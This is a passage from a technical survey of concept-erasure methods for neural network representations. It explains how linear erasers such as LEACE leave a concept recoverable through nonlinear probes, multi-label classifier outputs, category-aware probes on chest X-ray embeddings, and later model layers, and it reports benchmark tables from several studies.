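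In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tried to hide concepts from nonlinear classifiers by using kernels. A kernel classifier in effect adds new coordinates, such as products of the old ones, and draws a flat boundary in the larger space. After linear erasure, one could still identify gender in GloVe and BERT representations with over 99% accuracy. They then ran R-LACE's contest between eraser and classifier in the larger space, using an approximation because an exact solution would take time proportional to the fourth power of the number of examples. The resulting eraser stopped classifiers that used the same kernel, but classifiers with other kernels recovered the concept.

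*MANCE*, the 2026 preprint introduced earlier, trains a neural network to predict the concept and finds the direction that would change the prediction fastest for each activation. It keeps only the part of that direction along which the activation's nearest neighbours among unedited activations vary. It then removes some of the activation's component along that part, with a limit on how far the activation can move. It repeats these steps many times, training a new network every eight rounds. Its strongest version, MANCE++, starts with LEACE and then deletes the two directions in which the classes' covariances differ most.

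The study tested 39 combinations of concept and model, covering sycophancy, gender and safety in the middle layers of 13 language models. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate a newly trained neural network was than always guessing the more common label. Each column sets a different limit on how much accuracy can be lost on a control concept, such as profession when the target is gender. The number in brackets is how many combinations the eraser kept within that limit.

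| Eraser | Loss of at most 1 point | At most 3 points | At most 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38) | 18.6 (39) | 18.6 (39) |
| INLP | 14.1 (38) | 13.8 (39) | 13.6 (39) |
| LEACE, then the covariance step | 9.6 (30) | 8.9 (38) | 8.9 (39) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (37) | 0.0 (39) |

The covariance step alone removes about half of the information that LEACE leaves, so much of that information lies in a few simple differences in how the classes vary. Restricting the edits to directions in which nearby activations vary also helps. Without this restriction, steps of similar size left 6 to 10 points of leakage and exceeded the limit on damage in many combinations.

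*MANCE* describes these results as the state of the art, but the comparison favours methods that edit in many steps. For each of these methods, the paper reports the step whose test accuracy came closest to chance, while LEACE has only one step. The paper's tables are also inconsistent about how often Obliviator, the strongest earlier nonlinear eraser, stayed within the limits, so the size of the improvement over Obliviator is unclear.

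Detecting this kind of leak requires training nonlinear probes on the erased activations, preferably of several types, because an eraser that defeats one type may not defeat another. *MANCE* measured leakage with only one type, a two-layer network, and offers no guarantee against others. MANCE removes more than LEACE, but it takes about eight minutes on a fast graphics processor instead of seconds, and it can damage related information. MANCE++ reduced gender prediction to chance in 3 of the 13 models when profession accuracy was allowed to drop by at most one point, and in 12 when it was allowed to drop by up to five.

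A guarantee against every possible probe would require the whole distribution of activations, not only its average, to be the same in both classes.

### Labels from a linear classifier

People often erase a concept, such as gender, from activations and then train a linear classifier on them for some other task. In their paper on log-linear guardedness, Ravfogel and colleagues show that when this classifier has more than two labels, its predictions can reveal gender even if no linear model can read gender from the activations.

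Their example uses the exclusive-or arrangement, with one cluster of points in each quadrant of the plane. Train a classifier with four labels, whose weight vectors are

(1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1).

The classifier computes one score per label and picks the label with the highest score. For the point (1, −1) the scores are 0, −2, 0 and 2, so it picks the fourth label. The label identifies the quadrant, and the quadrant determines Z. A second linear model given only the label can therefore recover Z perfectly by giving positive weight to the first and third labels and negative weight to the others.

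The scores contain no linear information about Z, because each is a weighted sum of guarded activations. Picking the highest score is the nonlinear step, and it turns information already in the scores into a form that a linear model can use.

A classifier with two labels divides the points with a single line. If the line passes through the centre and between the clusters, each side has one cluster from each class, so the label doesn't help to predict Z. If the line cuts off only the cluster at (1, 1), every point beyond it has Z = 1, compared with a third of the points on the other side. This label carries 0.31 bits of information about Z, while the four-way label carries the full 1 bit.

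Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a classifier's binary labels can't leak the concept, but they assume a stricter kind of guardedness. They consider only predictors that give one of two fixed probabilities, such as 75% or 25%, depending on which side of a line a point lies. Any predictor of Z from a binary label is then one of these predictors, and guardedness already rules out their success. The exclusive-or points don't meet this stricter condition, because a line that cuts off one corner classifies 75% of them correctly. LEACE's guarantee about convex losses is therefore not enough for the theorem to apply.

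If the two values of the concept Z are equally common and no linear classifier predicts Z with more than 51% accuracy, then the rate at which any binary linear classifier chooses a given label differs by at most two percentage points between the two values of Z.

The experiments used R-LACE to hide gender in BERT activations of short biographies. Ordinary classifiers that chose between two professions leaked little about gender. The researchers also trained pairs of classifiers together, so that the first would assign labels from which the second could predict gender. When the first used two labels, some information leaked, which the researchers attribute to R-LACE generalising imperfectly to new examples. With four to eight labels, the second classifier recovered gender almost completely.

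That result shows that labels revealing the concept exist, but not that a classifier trained to predict professions would produce them. Together, the two classifiers amount to a neural network with four to eight hidden units, so the experiment is close to testing the activations with a nonlinear probe.

An ordinary classifier is easier to check. We can apply it to new examples and count how common each value of the concept is under each predicted label, or train a probe to predict the concept from the labels alone. Ensuring that no classifier's labels reveal the concept would require nonlinear erasure, which has the drawbacks described above. Even then, if most nurses in the data are women, an accurate prediction of "nurse" is evidence about gender, and an eraser can remove that evidence only by making the prediction less accurate.

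### Probes that know the task category

Two classes can have equal averages overall but different averages within every category of some other label. We saw an example when LEACE removed a concept z that agreed with a task label m 80% of the time. Both labels were +1 or −1, and what remained of the activation was

m − 0.6z + noise.

Among examples with m = 1, the remaining score averages 0.4 when z = 1 and 1.6 when z = −1. Among examples with m = −1, the averages are −1.6 and −0.4. The variables m and z agree often enough that the score averages zero overall for both values of z, so a linear probe for z learns nothing. But among examples with the same m, the averages for the two values of z are 1.2 apart. With the noise used earlier (standard deviation 0.4), someone who knows m can use the score to distinguish the two values of z with an AUROC of 0.98.

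No linear eraser can avoid this, as the earlier proof about chest tubes shows. When the concept and the task are related, average activations that are equal across the concept's values overall can't also be equal across them within every task category, unless all the categories have the same average activation.

He and colleagues measured the resulting leak in 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a chest tube and 11% of those without. They used LEACE to hide the tube in embeddings from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays, and tested on new patients. Each attack used logistic regression or a small neural network, whichever did better on validation data.

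| How the attacker looks for the tube | Before erasure | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| From the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 |
| Within each diagnosis, with the diagnosis known | 0.870 | 0.771 |
| The same, with logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 |

The 0.771 shows that the erased embeddings reveal something about the tube beyond the diagnosis, because the diagnosis can't help to distinguish between patients who share it. A hospital might miss this if it only compared the 0.804 with the AUROC of 0.886 from guessing by diagnosis alone.

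Most of that 0.771 depends on the neural network, so it combines the effect of knowing the diagnosis with ordinary nonlinear leakage. The 0.606 from logistic regression isolates the linear part but includes estimation error. To separate the linear leak from this error, the researchers fitted LEACE on the same embeddings they then attacked. Logistic regression still had an AUROC of 0.564 among patients without a collapsed lung and 0.530 among those with one. In these data, then, there is a real but small leak from this cause alone: the averages match overall but not within each diagnosis.

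The same caution applies to the larger experiment, with 85 pairs of facial attributes and four image models. After LEACE, the AUROC within categories was high, at 0.860 to 0.900, but a neural network that didn't know the category did about as well, at 0.863 to 0.903. For embeddings from CLIP, a widely used image model, a logistic regression attacker that knew the category had an AUROC of only 0.579, rising to 0.619 for the third of pairs with the strongest association, as the theory predicts.

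To detect the leak, a probe needs the task category as an extra input, and its score has to be calculated separately within each category. Comparing erasers by their overall scores can even lead to choosing the wrong one. TC-LEACE, the variant mentioned earlier that He and colleagues fit within each diagnosis, does not remove the overall difference due to diagnosis. An attacker with only the embedding had a higher overall AUROC after TC-LEACE (0.857) than after LEACE (0.804), but within diagnoses the AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.767 after TC-LEACE and 0.771 after LEACE.

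The main benefit of TC-LEACE was that it preserved more performance on the medical task than LEACE. A linear probe's AUROC for detecting a collapsed lung fell from 0.907 to 0.731 after LEACE, but only to 0.865 after TC-LEACE. However, TC-LEACE does not provide overall guardedness, so a linear probe can still use signs of a collapsed lung to guess that a patient has a tube. The method also needs labels for both the diagnosis and the tube, and enough examples of every combination. For the facial attributes, it preserved task performance better than LEACE only in strongly associated pairs.

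A cruder correction uses each image's true tube label to subtract the average difference between images with and without a tube, like the label-based subtraction in the earlier comparison of erasers. Part of that difference is due to diagnosis, so the subtraction shifts the embeddings of patients with the same diagnosis by different amounts depending on whether they have a tube. This made tubes easier to detect within diagnoses than they were in the original embeddings, raising the neural network's AUROC by 0.066 to 0.142, depending on the image model.

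A concept can return even after perfect nonlinear erasure. Suppose the diagnosis and the tube are unrelated, each is present half the time, and the eraser leaves a single bit that is 1 when exactly one of them is present. No probe can use that bit alone to guess better than chance whether the tube is present, but anyone who also knows the diagnosis can work it out. He and colleagues prove that when the diagnosis and the tube are related, activations that contain no information about the tube on their own must contain some once the diagnosis is known, unless they also contain no information about the diagnosis.

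### Later layers of the same model

A model's later layers are nonlinear, so they can recover a concept the way a nonlinear probe does. If the next layer contained the two hidden units that solved the exclusive-or example, a linear probe would fail before that layer and succeed after it.

Zhang and colleagues saw a concept return in later layers of AION-1, the astronomy model described earlier. They used LEACE on the first of its 12 blocks to erase information about how spread out a galaxy's light is, then trained new linear probes at every later stage. The table shows the R² of these probes on galaxies not used for fitting.

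| Stage | No erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Output of block 1, where they applied LEACE | 0.903 | 0.000 |
| After the attention step of block 2 | 0.912 | 0.909 |
| End of the encoder | 0.936 | 0.913 |

After a single attention step, the quantity was almost as readable as it had been before the erasure. In this step, each token's activation takes in a weighted average of information from the others. AION-1 represents a galaxy with 585 tokens, 576 of them for patches of the image. The researchers fitted LEACE to the average of a galaxy's token activations and then applied it to every token, so its guarantee covers only that average. This could explain how the quantity became readable again.

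For example, suppose some coordinate is +1 at a central patch and −1 at an outer patch for spread-out galaxies, and −1 and +1 for compact ones. The unweighted average of the two patches is zero for both kinds. An attention step that gives the central patch a weight of 0.75 and the outer patch 0.25 produces +0.5 for spread-out galaxies and −0.5 for compact ones. Zhang and colleagues did not establish whether AION-1 does something like this, or whether it recomputes the erased representation or forms a different one.

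The recovered representation of the galaxy's extent did not fully replace the original. Applying the eraser made redshift harder to read, lowering its R² by 0.105 at the output of block 1, and about half of that drop remained at the end of the encoder.

Recovery also makes erasing a concept at one layer a risky way to judge how much a model relies on it. Replacing each galaxy's image with a compact blob of the same brightness lowered the R² of the model's redshift predictions from 0.931 to 0.556. This drop isn't directly comparable to the smaller one from erasure, because the blob also removes other image details and the erasure result comes from a linear probe. But the erasure may have had a small effect partly because later layers quickly recovered the information.

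Detecting recovery requires new probes at every later stage as well as where the edit took place. If the model has many tokens, it also makes sense to probe individual tokens as well as their average. Fitting the eraser to individual tokens gives a guarantee for token activations pooled over positions, but that guarantee doesn't transfer exactly to the average. When Zhang and colleagues erased a measure of dust from one attention head this way, the R² of a linear probe on the average fell from 0.264 to 0.014, but not to zero.

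A stronger remedy is to erase the concept again after every layer, but each erasure can also remove useful information, and the damage accumulates. In the LLaMA-7B experiment described earlier, applying LEACE at every layer more than doubled the model's loss. Each erasure still guaranteed only that linear probes would fail.
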